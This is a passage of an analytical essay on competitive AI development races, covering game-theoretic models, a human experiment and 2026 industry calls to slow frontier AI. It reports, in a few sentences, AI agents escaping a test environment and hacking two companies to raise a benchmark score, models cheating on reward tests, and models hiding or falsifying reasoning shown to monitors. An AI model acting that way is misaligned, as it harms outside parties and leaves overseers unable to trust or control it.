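Now suppose that every team knows the others' capabilities, and that the best team leads the next by Δ. If the leader's safety level is s, the second team can overtake only by setting its own below s − Δ. Overtaking would give it a payoff of about s − Δ, while staying behind gives it s(1 − e). The leader can therefore discourage the attempt by setting its safety level at Δ/e. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If it discovers that its lead is only 0.1, it cuts its safety level to 0.1 to stay ahead, and the chance rises to 90%.

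The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | e | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row, teams are safest when they know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, so the winner is reckless only when all the teams are weak. When all capabilities are public, two strong teams can also take risks because they are close in capability. Teams are usually safer knowing only their own capability than knowing everyone's, but the last row shows the reverse when capability matters little and enmity is moderate.

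A public release supplies this kind of knowledge. Once ChatGPT was out, Google could test LaMDA against it and learn something about both companies' positions. But ChatGPT revealed more about demand than about technology. In this model, news of demand raises e, because in a bigger market a team loses more if a rival wins. That seems closer to what happened in the winter of 2022. With two teams, μ = 2 and all capabilities public, raising e from 0.5 to 1 increases the chance of disaster from 23% to 42%, even though the teams learn nothing new about each other's capabilities.

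### Joining a race with a negative expected value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), models firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety lowers the risk of what they call "doom" but delays AGI. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

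They also found a critical market size above which firms race even though AGI has a negative expected value for them. Below that size, firms can expect to benefit from achieving AGI. Dziuda explained in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that firms in the larger market race "because other firms are racing." A firm that stays out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by a rival's AGI, so it may as well try to win.

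Suppose, using invented numbers, that three firms are racing and there is a 40% chance of a catastrophe in which every firm, including any that stayed out, would lose 100. A fourth firm expects to lose 40 if it stays out. If it joins, the chance of catastrophe rises to 44%, but without a catastrophe the firm has a one in four chance of winning a prize of 100. Its expected result is −44 + 0.56 × 25 = −30. The firm does better by joining, although all four firms then expect to lose 30 and none would have wanted to start the race.

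This helps explain why some AI executives warn about catastrophe while spending billions on development, and why they might sincerely want rules that bind everyone. It also resembles Altman's argument to Musk in 2015 that nobody could stop AI, so someone other than Google should build it first. But Altman also said his project would be safer, whereas the firm in the example joins only for its share of the prize.

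Extra money always brings AGI closer. When the number of competitors is below the critical size, it can also pay for enough safety work to reduce the risk, but above that size it increases the risk. ChatGPT attracted both new competitors and new money, so by this reasoning the number of competitors may have determined whether the money reduced the risk.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimated how much time a race might save. Its model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three labs divide their compute between capability research, safety research and customers. Slower progress gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability, but also leaves the labs running dangerous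 models for longer.

In the model, each lab wants to reach AGI early because it discounts future profits by 0.25% a month and because being early improves its odds of winning a commercial prize. A lab one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, instead of one in three. Moving faster also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out all three businesses, but each lab counts only a third of the risk it adds.

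Gan then asked how much an extra month must reduce cumulative hazard, the monthly risk added up over the whole period, to justify the delay. Under a common rule for all the labs, a reduction of only 0.25 percentage points makes up for the wait. A lab choosing alone requires 0.75 points, three times as much, because it counts only a third of the benefit. Competition for the prize adds another 7.5 points, so a racing lab accepts a month's delay only if it cuts the hazard by about 8.3 points.

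| | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs, no reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule cuts research more than 800-fold, yet the takeoff period is less than four times as long. The reason is in Gan's formula for the arrival time T of a lab that spends a share x of its compute on research:

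2^(T/12) = 1 + √(0.5/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1).

The square root reflects his assumption that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research. The powers of 2 reflect the growth of compute, which doubles every six months and so doubles the pace of research every year. If a lab halves its research share from 50% to 25%, then √(0.5/0.25) is 1.414 and 2^1.5 − 1 is 1.828. Multiplying them and adding 1 gives 3.586. Since 2^1.842 is 3.586, T is 12 × 1.842, or 22.1 months. Halving the research share delays arrival by only about four months, because the lab reaches the later stages with much more compute than it would have had at full speed.

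Gan's inputs are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and he set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose to spend 50% on research. The model therefore assumes, rather than predicts, that racing takes 18 months, and calculates how much slower a common rule would be. The 69-month path is also close to a halt in research, which no company has proposed. If the rule can delay arrival by at most 12 months, the takeoff period lasts 30 months and the chance of catastrophe is still 47%.

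The result depends heavily on how dangerous AI is. If full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe rather than 75%, a common rule lowers the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69. The contest then accounts for about 44% of the difference instead of 65%, averaged over the order in which Gan removes the contest and the labs' neglect of shared danger. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, impatience and that neglect would push the labs past 50% research even without a contest. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%. Those surveys don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so the right figure for his model should be higher, but nobody knows by how much.

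He is pessimistic about one lab slowing down alone. If one of the three labs cut its research to the common-rule level, its rivals would slow only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what a common rule would achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, because in their model a firm that credibly commits to caution leads its rivals to slow down too. In Gan's model, the rivals' response depends on the size of the prize, and with a small prize they could speed up.

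### When rivals can hold back

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the most pessimistic account of whether danger can restrain a race. It argues that the size of a shared catastrophe doesn't deter anyone. Each company compares launching first with letting a rival launch first, and if the same catastrophe threatens in both cases, it cancels out of the comparison, however bad it is.

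That holds only if a company's own restraint does not reduce the risk. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assumed that restraint can reduce it. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop their capabilities and can change speed at any time. Safety improves at a constant rate g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Whenever the leading firm's capabilities exceed the level of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The leader can therefore make both firms safer by slowing down.

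Let α be the rate at which a firm's profits grow with its own capability, and β the rate at which they shrink as its rival improves. What the firms do depends on the danger of racing, which Fudenberg and Koh summarize as a constant rate of disaster:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and two firms that are level with safety cannot sustain a permanent slowdown.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and slowing down are both equilibria.
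- Above (1 − g)α, slowing down remains an equilibrium but unconditional racing does not.

With the paper's illustrative values, α = 2 and β = 1, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1 if safety advances at half the firms' top speed, and 0.1 and 0.2 if it advances at nine-tenths of top speed. Much smaller dangers are enough to sustain restraint in the second case, because a firm that keeps pace with safety grows almost as fast as one that races.

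In the middle range, each firm's behaviour depends on what it expects the other to do. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, and that people who favour racing overestimate its benefits. Those people tend to describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the best choice whatever the opponent does. If the paper is right, someone who races because they believe the other side will never stop may be making the other side less likely to stop.

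In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threat of a lasting race can keep both firms to a slowdown. If either breaks away, both race from then on. The threat works only if each firm can see when its rival has broken away. When firms keep new models secret for a time before deploying them, a firm that breaks away can build a lead before its rival responds. In part of the middle range, the firms can sustain the slowdown only if this delay is short enough, but racing is possible with any delay.

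The two models seem to disagree about whether information is dangerous because they differ in what firms can do with it. In Armstrong's model, teams choose their level of safety once, so they can only use information to judge how close the race is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other, so they can also use it to check that a rival is holding back. A product launch is much more useful for judging the race than for checking on a rival, because competitors learn how good a company's model was when it was finished but very little about what the company has trained since. ChatGPT could therefore alarm Google without giving it any reason to trust OpenAI to slow down.

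### People in a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested some of these ideas on 338 people recruited online. Participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round they chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more immediately, whatever the opponent did:

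| Payment for the round | Opponent chose Safe | Opponent chose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Participant chose Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Participant chose Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. After each round from then on, it had a 20% chance of ending, for an average of nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, or the two players split the prize if they were level. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. This risk rose with how often they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Someone in the 60% group who chose Unsafe in six rounds out of nine faced a 40% risk. Losers always kept their smaller earnings.

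The results supported neither of the hypotheses registered in advance. People chose Unsafe about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and their general willingness to take risks, measured by a separate task, did not predict their choices.

The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions, and the clearest was that people tended to copy their opponents. For a participant who was level in the race and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. That would raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

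The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant in an analysis that ignored first-round choices (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe while their opponent chose Safe, the estimates point slightly the other way, with those ahead a little more likely to choose Unsafe again.

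Everyone in the experiment had a rival, so the results can't show how much competition itself increased risk-taking. Recklessness also endangered only the person who chose it, whereas in the models above it endangers everyone. Company executives, unlike the participants, have boards, lawyers and months to decide. The copying is still relevant, because a company that sees a competitor cut corners faces much the same choice.

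### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven language models and added versions with three to five players. Their team included both researchers from the original experiment. They first tested the models' understanding of the game with 41 questions about the rules, the current position and the expected payments. Some models recalled the rules well but had trouble keeping track of the race or calculating what a choice was worth.

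The models had no common strategy. Two models could choose Unsafe equally often overall but respond quite differently to an opponent's move or to being behind. Adding players had no consistent effect. Choices sometimes changed when the researchers supplied correct arithmetic or relabelled the answers, even though the game was the same. The team calls its findings exploratory. They are a good reason not to substitute language models for people in this kind of research, and they provide almost no evidence about how companies behave.

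### More than one winner

In Armstrong's model, the race ends when the first team finishes. In the market since ChatGPT, many businesses have so far paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, and a leading model has soon lost its customers to newer ones. Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025) models a race in which every competitor ends up with a product and chooses how few restrictions to place on it. A less restricted product is stronger, but the least restricted one determines the risk of a catastrophe that affects everyone.

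A competitor's chance of winning, or its share of the market, is x^α divided by the sum of all competitors' x^α, where x is the strength of its product. (This α is unrelated to Fudenberg and Koh's.) If one of two products is twice as strong as the other, it gets two-thirds of the market when α is 1 and 97% when α is 5. When α is high enough, all competitors drop all restrictions, even if they fear the catastrophe far more than they value winning. So if a small advantage brings most of the customers, a prize that rivals can share doesn't by itself make a race safe.

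Polborn finds that two competitors are usually more dangerous than many, because a slightly stronger product is less likely to change who wins when there are more competitors. In his formula, if the prize is a tenth as large as the loss from a catastrophe, the incentive to loosen restrictions is about a third weaker with five competitors than with two. The advantage of having more competitors disappears for larger prizes. If the prize is as large as the loss, three competitors are as dangerous as two.

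| Model | Who gets the prize | Effect of more competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The first team to finish | Usually more danger |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | The first firm to reach AGI | More danger |
| Gan | One lab, with better odds for arriving early | More danger in the cases he calculated |
| Polborn | One competitor, or all in proportion to strength | Less danger if the prize is small compared with the catastrophe |

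Polborn also co-wrote the 2026 paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, so the disagreement comes from the assumptions rather than from rival schools of thought. A regulator therefore can't determine from theory alone whether to prefer two AI companies or ten.

Companies still race when there is no single winner. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms earn profits continuously and the competition has no end point, but they still race when the danger is low. They race less hard when the prize depends less on speed. In Gan's model, halving that dependence means three labs take 29.4 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, so that nobody could get ahead, they would slow to the pace of the common rule. Releasing a chatbot doesn't have that effect, because it shows competitors what a company can do without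 giving them the means to do it.

Companies could also agree in advance to share extraordinary profits from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adapts Armstrong's model to study such an agreement. Sharing makes losing less painful, which is equivalent to lowering e. In Armstrong's table of results, with two teams, μ = 2 and public capabilities, halving e nearly halves the chance of disaster.

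However, companies act on the future they expect, and many of their leaders expect the race to AGI to be more decisive than competition in today's market. Trout argues that we should assume these leaders are rational and believe that winning the race amounts to deciding humanity's fate. Someone who believes that will behave like the teams in Armstrong's model, even while selling subscriptions in a market with several successful companies.

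### Safety that doesn't cost speed

In Armstrong's model, teams lose one unit of speed for every unit of safety. The firms in the 2026 paper by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also have to choose between speed and safety. But Trout points out that safety work is often hard to separate from improving the product.

A small change to Armstrong's model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that safety work improves the product enough to offset half of the ground it loses, so a team's score is c − s/2. Lowering safety then gains only half as much ground on rivals, and the equilibrium level of safety doubles to 2μ/(en). With four teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster falls from 75% to 50%.

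Safety work that doesn't slow capability research can also encourage labs to do more of that research. In Gan's model, each lab's safety share was raised from 5% to 25% of its compute, taking chips away from customers if necessary. The labs then increased capability research from 50% to 75%, which was all their remaining compute. The chance of catastrophe fell from 75% to 53.6%, but the same safety spending under a common rule reduced it to 4.1%. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, faster safety progress makes restraint easier, because firms that keep pace with it can grow faster. Whether better safety research calms a race may therefore depend on whether companies let it limit their speed or use it to justify going faster.

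These models mostly leave out customers. In Gan's model, labs use nearly half of their compute to serve customers, but the model doesn't count the revenue. Gan acknowledges that including it could change both the speed of development and who benefits. With revenue included, slowing down would cost a lab less, because chips moved from research to serving customers would earn money. But a lab that fell behind would soon have fewer customers. Adding customers who reward safety would help mainly with the product faults they notice, and much less with catastrophic misuse.

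## Attempts to slow development while competing

In most models of an AI race, a developer that slows down alone loses much more than one whose rivals slow down too, so developers that dislike the race have good reason to slow down together. Campaigners asked them to do so in 2023, and none did. In 2026 the heads of several leading American developers said they wanted to slow down. That makes 2026 a better test of whether market pressure prevents a slowdown, though an imperfect one, because competition law and fear of China also made slowing down harder.

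### The six-month pause of 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signers wanted developers to spend the time agreeing on shared safety rules that outside experts would check, and they wanted governments to impose a pause if companies refused.

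No leading developer agreed to the pause. Google merged its laboratories in April and was training Gemini by May. In July Anthropic released Claude 2, Meta released Llama 2, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced xAI. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he did not present this as a response to the letter. The proposed terms favoured companies that were behind, since they could have kept training until they matched GPT-4.

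Dario Amodei still thinks the pause proposed in a 2023 open letter "made little sense". In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that the models of the time were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so researchers would have learned little from studying them. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable objection to pausing for research, but the letter also asked for common rules and outside checks, which companies could have started to draft in 2023.

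### The staff statement of July 2026

Two events in the summer of 2026 led people to take the idea of a slowdown more seriously. On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test.

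A week later, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures on 28 July, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026), and soon more than 1,200. The signers wrote that every company and country was "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

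The statement is unusually good evidence of the pressure because its signers included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, who are senior enough to know why their companies don't slow down. But Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, which makes the statement less independent. The claim that nobody can slow down alone also gives a company that doesn't want to slow down an excuse not to. John Schulman, who signed as chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted developers to start designing the tools voluntarily, before the government got involved.

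Tools for checking how much compute AI developers use for training would mainly relieve the pressure from rivals, at home and abroad. Developers would have less reason to fear that competitors were secretly pulling ahead. They would still face pressure from customers who prefer the best model on sale and investors who expect growth, until governments or companies used the tools to limit all developers.

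### Amodei's three steps

On 6 September Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Two days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", as Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

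In his essay, published on 12 September, Amodei wrote that he had changed his mind about slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown him what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an extra year or two before models became critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

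He proposed three steps, which affect the pressures on a developer differently:

| Step | Customers | Investors | Rivals abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators work inside each developer, with access like an employee's | No relief, since a rival can still release a better model sooner | Little change | No relief |
| Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed | Relief among the developers covered | Some relief, since no developer covered falls behind another, but their compute bills remain | More pressure, since developers elsewhere can catch up |
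| Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones | Relief from foreign competitors too | The same compute bills | Relief, if each side can check the other |

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its competitors did, but that is the only one of the three that needn't slow a company down. In February the company had dropped its promise to pause alone, and Amodei did not restore it. The timing of his plan is also awkward, because he thought the danger might be 6 to 12 months away, while parts of the second step needed government support and the third needed support from China.

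Musk replied "Dario is right" within hours, and Altman said that OpenAI would take similar steps. Martin reports in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that Google's leaders also agreed within a day. Demis Hassabis had less need to change his mind, since he had wanted international coordination for years, and one signer of the July statement had already cited him as a supporter of having the option to slow down. The three men gave up very little by agreeing, because Amodei was not asking anyone to slow down before the others did.

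Altman said that weekend that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's initial public offering. A private company doesn't have to explain a delayed model to public shareholders. But private investors soon proved less eager than OpenAI had hoped, so safety may not have been the only reason to wait.

AI stocks fell after the essay, which suggests that some investors thought a slowdown was a real possibility and disliked it. Two months later, Anthropic still completed the largest initial public offering in history. Its shareholders may have doubted that a slowdown would happen, or thought that a slowdown covering every competitor would do Anthropic little harm.

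### The White House accord

President Donald Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super intelligence" here is Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which also build their own models, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

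*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A developer should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether they could help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor should check them again. An independent board committee should receive all their reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

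The accord sets no limit on speed and no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as a finished achievement. On the same day, OpenAI launched products meant to make AI more independent, including a personal assistant. While Altman was presenting, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

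Gan applied his model of three competing laboratories to the accord and found that it would not slow them down. Each laboratory can still choose how much of its compute to spend on capability research and gains as much as before from speeding up. He accepts that audits could lower the risk by improving safety work.

This result follows almost directly from Gan's assumptions, because in the model a rule that doesn't apply to research spending cannot change it. In practice, strict auditors might still slow development. If they made every developer fix serious faults before continuing training, all of them would lose time but none would lose customers to another. However, the terms Mascellino lists only require auditors to assess the controls and don't give them the power to stop anything.

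Even without that power, the accord could reduce the advantage of skipping safety checks if all six companies keep to it. It does not change the reward for having the best model, investors' expectations or competition from China.

### Why competitors cannot simply agree

American competition law treats an agreement between rivals to reduce output much like an agreement to fix prices. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids both, and a good motive is a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe work, but the Court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Courts could well apply the same reasoning to developers that agreed to train more slowly for the sake of safety.

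A joint slowdown could also be very profitable. Under Zhang and colleagues' formula, if every rival improved half as fast, a typical leading model would keep about 25% of its market share after a year instead of 6%. Developers could earn money from each model for longer before replacing it, while customers would wait longer for better ones. Competition law exists to prevent such agreements between competitors, regardless of their effect on safety.

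On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which now owns xAI's business. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported that month in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*.

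To win, the subscribers will have to show that the companies agreed to something, since competitors can lawfully hold and publish the same opinion. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI representatives told reporters they had talked with Anthropic and Google about pausing development. These talks could help the subscribers more than Musk's three-word reply, but they don't by themselves prove an agreement. If the companies never slowed down, the subscribers will also struggle to show that anyone received a worse chatbot as a result.

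The Associated Press also reported that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to hold safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Both have a point, because companies can usually share test methods or publish common standards without breaking the law, but a joint limit on the speed of research carries much more legal risk.

Companies can legally slow development without a private agreement. Any of them can slow down alone, and all of them can ask Congress to limit everyone, because the Constitution protects lobbying even when competitors do it together. Competition law is therefore a good explanation for the lack of a private agreement, but not for a company's decision to keep its own research at full speed.

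### Whom a slowdown would help

Sacks called Amodei's proposal "a regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets rules written to protect itself. Chinese analysts made the same charge in Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026). Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology institute in Beijing, said the leaders were trying to turn short-term leads into "lasting institutional barriers". Liu Dian of Fudan University argued that big companies could absorb the cost of tests and audits while smaller ones would struggle. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper and Sacks has long opposed AI regulation, so neither is neutral, but the argument about costs is sound. A hypothetical audit bill of $50 million a year would be 0.1% of OpenAI's revenue of about $50 billion, but 5% of revenue for a company that brings in $1 billion.

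In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raises a similar concern, though he supports regulation and agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. Amodei's company was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares, and Karpf does not think someone in that position should set the pace for everyone else.

Amodei's later proposals partly answer the charge of regulatory capture. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and wider measures to pace the frontier. Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from liability. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agreed on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Companies that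 want protection usually ask Congress to override stricter state laws or shield them from lawsuits. Amodei's terms would still leave Anthropic among the leaders, but would expose it to stricter rules and more lawsuits than a self-serving law would.

The Trump administration opposed slowing development mainly because of China. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out an American pause, arguing that "the Chinese won't pause", Curi and colleagues reported. Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China.

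Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that American developers lead by six months and cut their speed by a quarter, while Chinese developers keep their pace. After one year the Americans have made nine months' progress and their lead is down to three months. After two years the lead is gone, and the slowdown has gained the world only six months. As long as Chinese developers keep their pace, a slowdown cannot gain more time than the lead it uses up. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, are only months behind.

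Amodei replies that the United States can slow China down by other means. He supports limits on exports of advanced chips and stronger measures against distillation. If Chinese developers rely heavily on copying American models, their progress will also slow when those models improve more slowly. Nobody knows how heavily they rely on it, so the argument is much stronger for a delay of a few months than for one of two years.

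His third step is also difficult because he wants China to accept limits on speed while the United States keeps it short of chips. When he warned about a Chinese lead, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The two governments have at least agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Both sides would need a channel like this before they could verify compliance with a more ambitious agreement, though the hotline itself doesn't slow development.

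Critics also complained that the companies calling for restraint kept expanding. Global Times listed Anthropic's recent deals for compute: $35 billion with Lambda, $45 billion with Nscale, more than $100 billion over ten years with Amazon, and about $1.25 billion a month with SpaceX, which also owns one of Anthropic's competitors. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, said technology companies had a long history of publicly saying one thing and paying lobbyists "to do the very opposite".

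Amodei could sincerely want a common limit and still buy compute, since it is sensible to keep competing until there is one. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted some delays. But a cynical company would order about as many chips as a sincere one, so outsiders can't use chip orders to tell them apart. Lobbying is better evidence, because supporting a binding law does a company little harm if the law fails, and a law that passes also restrains its competitors.

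Mowshowitz has a more basic objection to Anthropic's strategy. Amodei believes in a "race to the top", in which a successful company's good practices spread to others. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and he says those companies then take more interest in those practices. Amodei admits that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and he thinks its safety standards are too low to make that worthwhile.

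### Keeping the best models inside

By November some employees wanted their companies to go further. According to *AI: The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026), Axios cited more than two dozen people in reporting that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed they could safely release their most capable models. Some wanted to keep future models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

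They had two main technical worries. Developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models find better ways to cheat. The most advanced models also seemed to be hiding their reasoning, or writing a false version of it for the people monitoring them. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back even if that put it at a disadvantage, and had already delayed part of one model's training to improve security.

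Withholding a model relieves some of the pressure on competitors. Their customers can't switch to it, and competitors can't train their own models on its answers. Withholding the model also avoids exposing the public to its faults, though outsiders learn less about those faults.

A company that keeps a model internal can still use it to write code, run experiments and build its successor. It also needs fewer chips to serve customers, so it can give more to its researchers. In Gan's model, a laboratory that raised the research share of its compute from 50% to 75% would finish the takeoff period in about 16 months instead of 18. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not by itself make it safe.

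Secrecy is also hard to keep. Rumours about an unreleased Claude probably led OpenAI to launch ChatGPT sooner in 2022, and by 2026 the companies were advertising their unreleased models. In September OpenAI announced that one of its models had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. In November an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by an unreleased version of Claude. Competitors, investors and researchers looking for a job could see who was ahead even though they could not buy either model.

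A developer would struggle to keep a model hidden for long, because it has to pay for compute and a hidden model brings in no subscriptions. It could still raise money by selling weaker models trained with the hidden one's help, selling the hidden model's discoveries, or seeking more investment based on what the model can do. All of these reward a developer for having the most capable hidden model. Withholding models would therefore move much of the competition from products to research, where rivals and regulators would find it harder to follow.

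The speed limit in Amodei's November outline is meant to address this problem by restricting how AI improves itself inside a company, whether or not anyone sells the result. It would limit something central to Anthropic's own plans, since the company had told prospective shareholders that it needs AI that can do AI research. The limit would depend on outside evaluators with access to unreleased models, and such evaluators have now begun working inside Anthropic.

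## How much of the race ChatGPT caused

Shortly before ChatGPT's third anniversary, Quartz wrote that OpenAI had "accidentally started an arms race". ChatGPT may have had a smaller effect, either bringing forward a race that another product would soon have started, or changing which companies raced and what they raced for without speeding up research.

If ChatGPT started the race, developers should have competed much less and scaled up their models more slowly before its release in November 2022 than after it. If it made the race happen sooner, similar products and investments should already have been under way. If it changed only who competed and what they aimed for, funding and products should have changed sharply while the largest models kept growing at the same rate as before.

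### Training compute before and after

The growth of training compute did not visibly change when ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Nine months earlier, *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), by the research institute Epoch AI, had reported growth of about fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year* used three times as much data and estimated growth of 4.1-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024. Training compute for the largest language models grew even faster until about mid-2020, when it caught up with that of the largest models of other kinds and slowed to about fivefold a year. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still gave a rate of fivefold a year since 2020.

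The institute also projected forward from GPT-3, which OpenAI trained with about 3 × 10^23 calculations and released in 2020:

| Model | Release | Projection at fourfold growth | Projection at fivefold growth | Estimated actual compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 4 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 |

OpenAI had trained GPT-4 before it released ChatGPT, so Gemini Ultra is a better test of ChatGPT's effect. Google built Gemini Ultra after declaring its code red, using the combined staff of two laboratories. The model appeared close to the date expected from the old trend, about two months early assuming fourfold growth, or three and a half months late assuming fivefold growth.

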